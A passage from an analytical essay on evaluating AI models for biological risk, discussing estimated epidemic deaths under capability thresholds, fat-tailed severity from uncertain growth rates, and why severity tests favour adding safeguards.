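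A third threshold concerns help in discovering new viruses. Crossing it as well raises the probability only slightly, to 1.3%, but it raises the estimated deaths per epidemic to 10 million, and the upper end of the range for that estimate from 10 million to 100 million. The median estimate of yearly deaths rises from 14,000 to 52,000. A test for this capability could provide some evidence about the worst outcomes. But Righetti chose these figures by judgment, drawing partly on Marani and colleagues' estimates for natural epidemics. Most of the sources Righetti compared imply an average of 1 to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but leaving out epidemics with more than 100 million deaths lowers this range to 0.4 to 1.1 million. Forecasters, especially subject experts, considered human-caused epidemics that large much less likely than the historical record implies.

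Studying how epidemics grow could provide some information about severity. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, points out that the number of deaths can have a heavy tail even when the growth rate behind it has a thin one. An epidemic that grows continuously at 10% a day for 100 days ends up about 22,000 times its original size. At 12% a day, it ends up about 163,000 times its original size, or 7.4 times as large. An uncertainty of two percentage points in the growth rate therefore produces a σ of 2 in the natural logarithm of the final size. Better estimates of how fast a disease would spread, and how soon a public response would slow it, could narrow the range of harm much more than another measurement of an AI model's laboratory skill.

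Even a test aimed at severity would be more useful for adding safeguards than for removing them. If a model passed a test on discovering new viruses, the developer would have reason to expect deadlier epidemics. If it failed, the developer would still have to consider known viruses, for which Righetti assumes an average of 2.5 million deaths.
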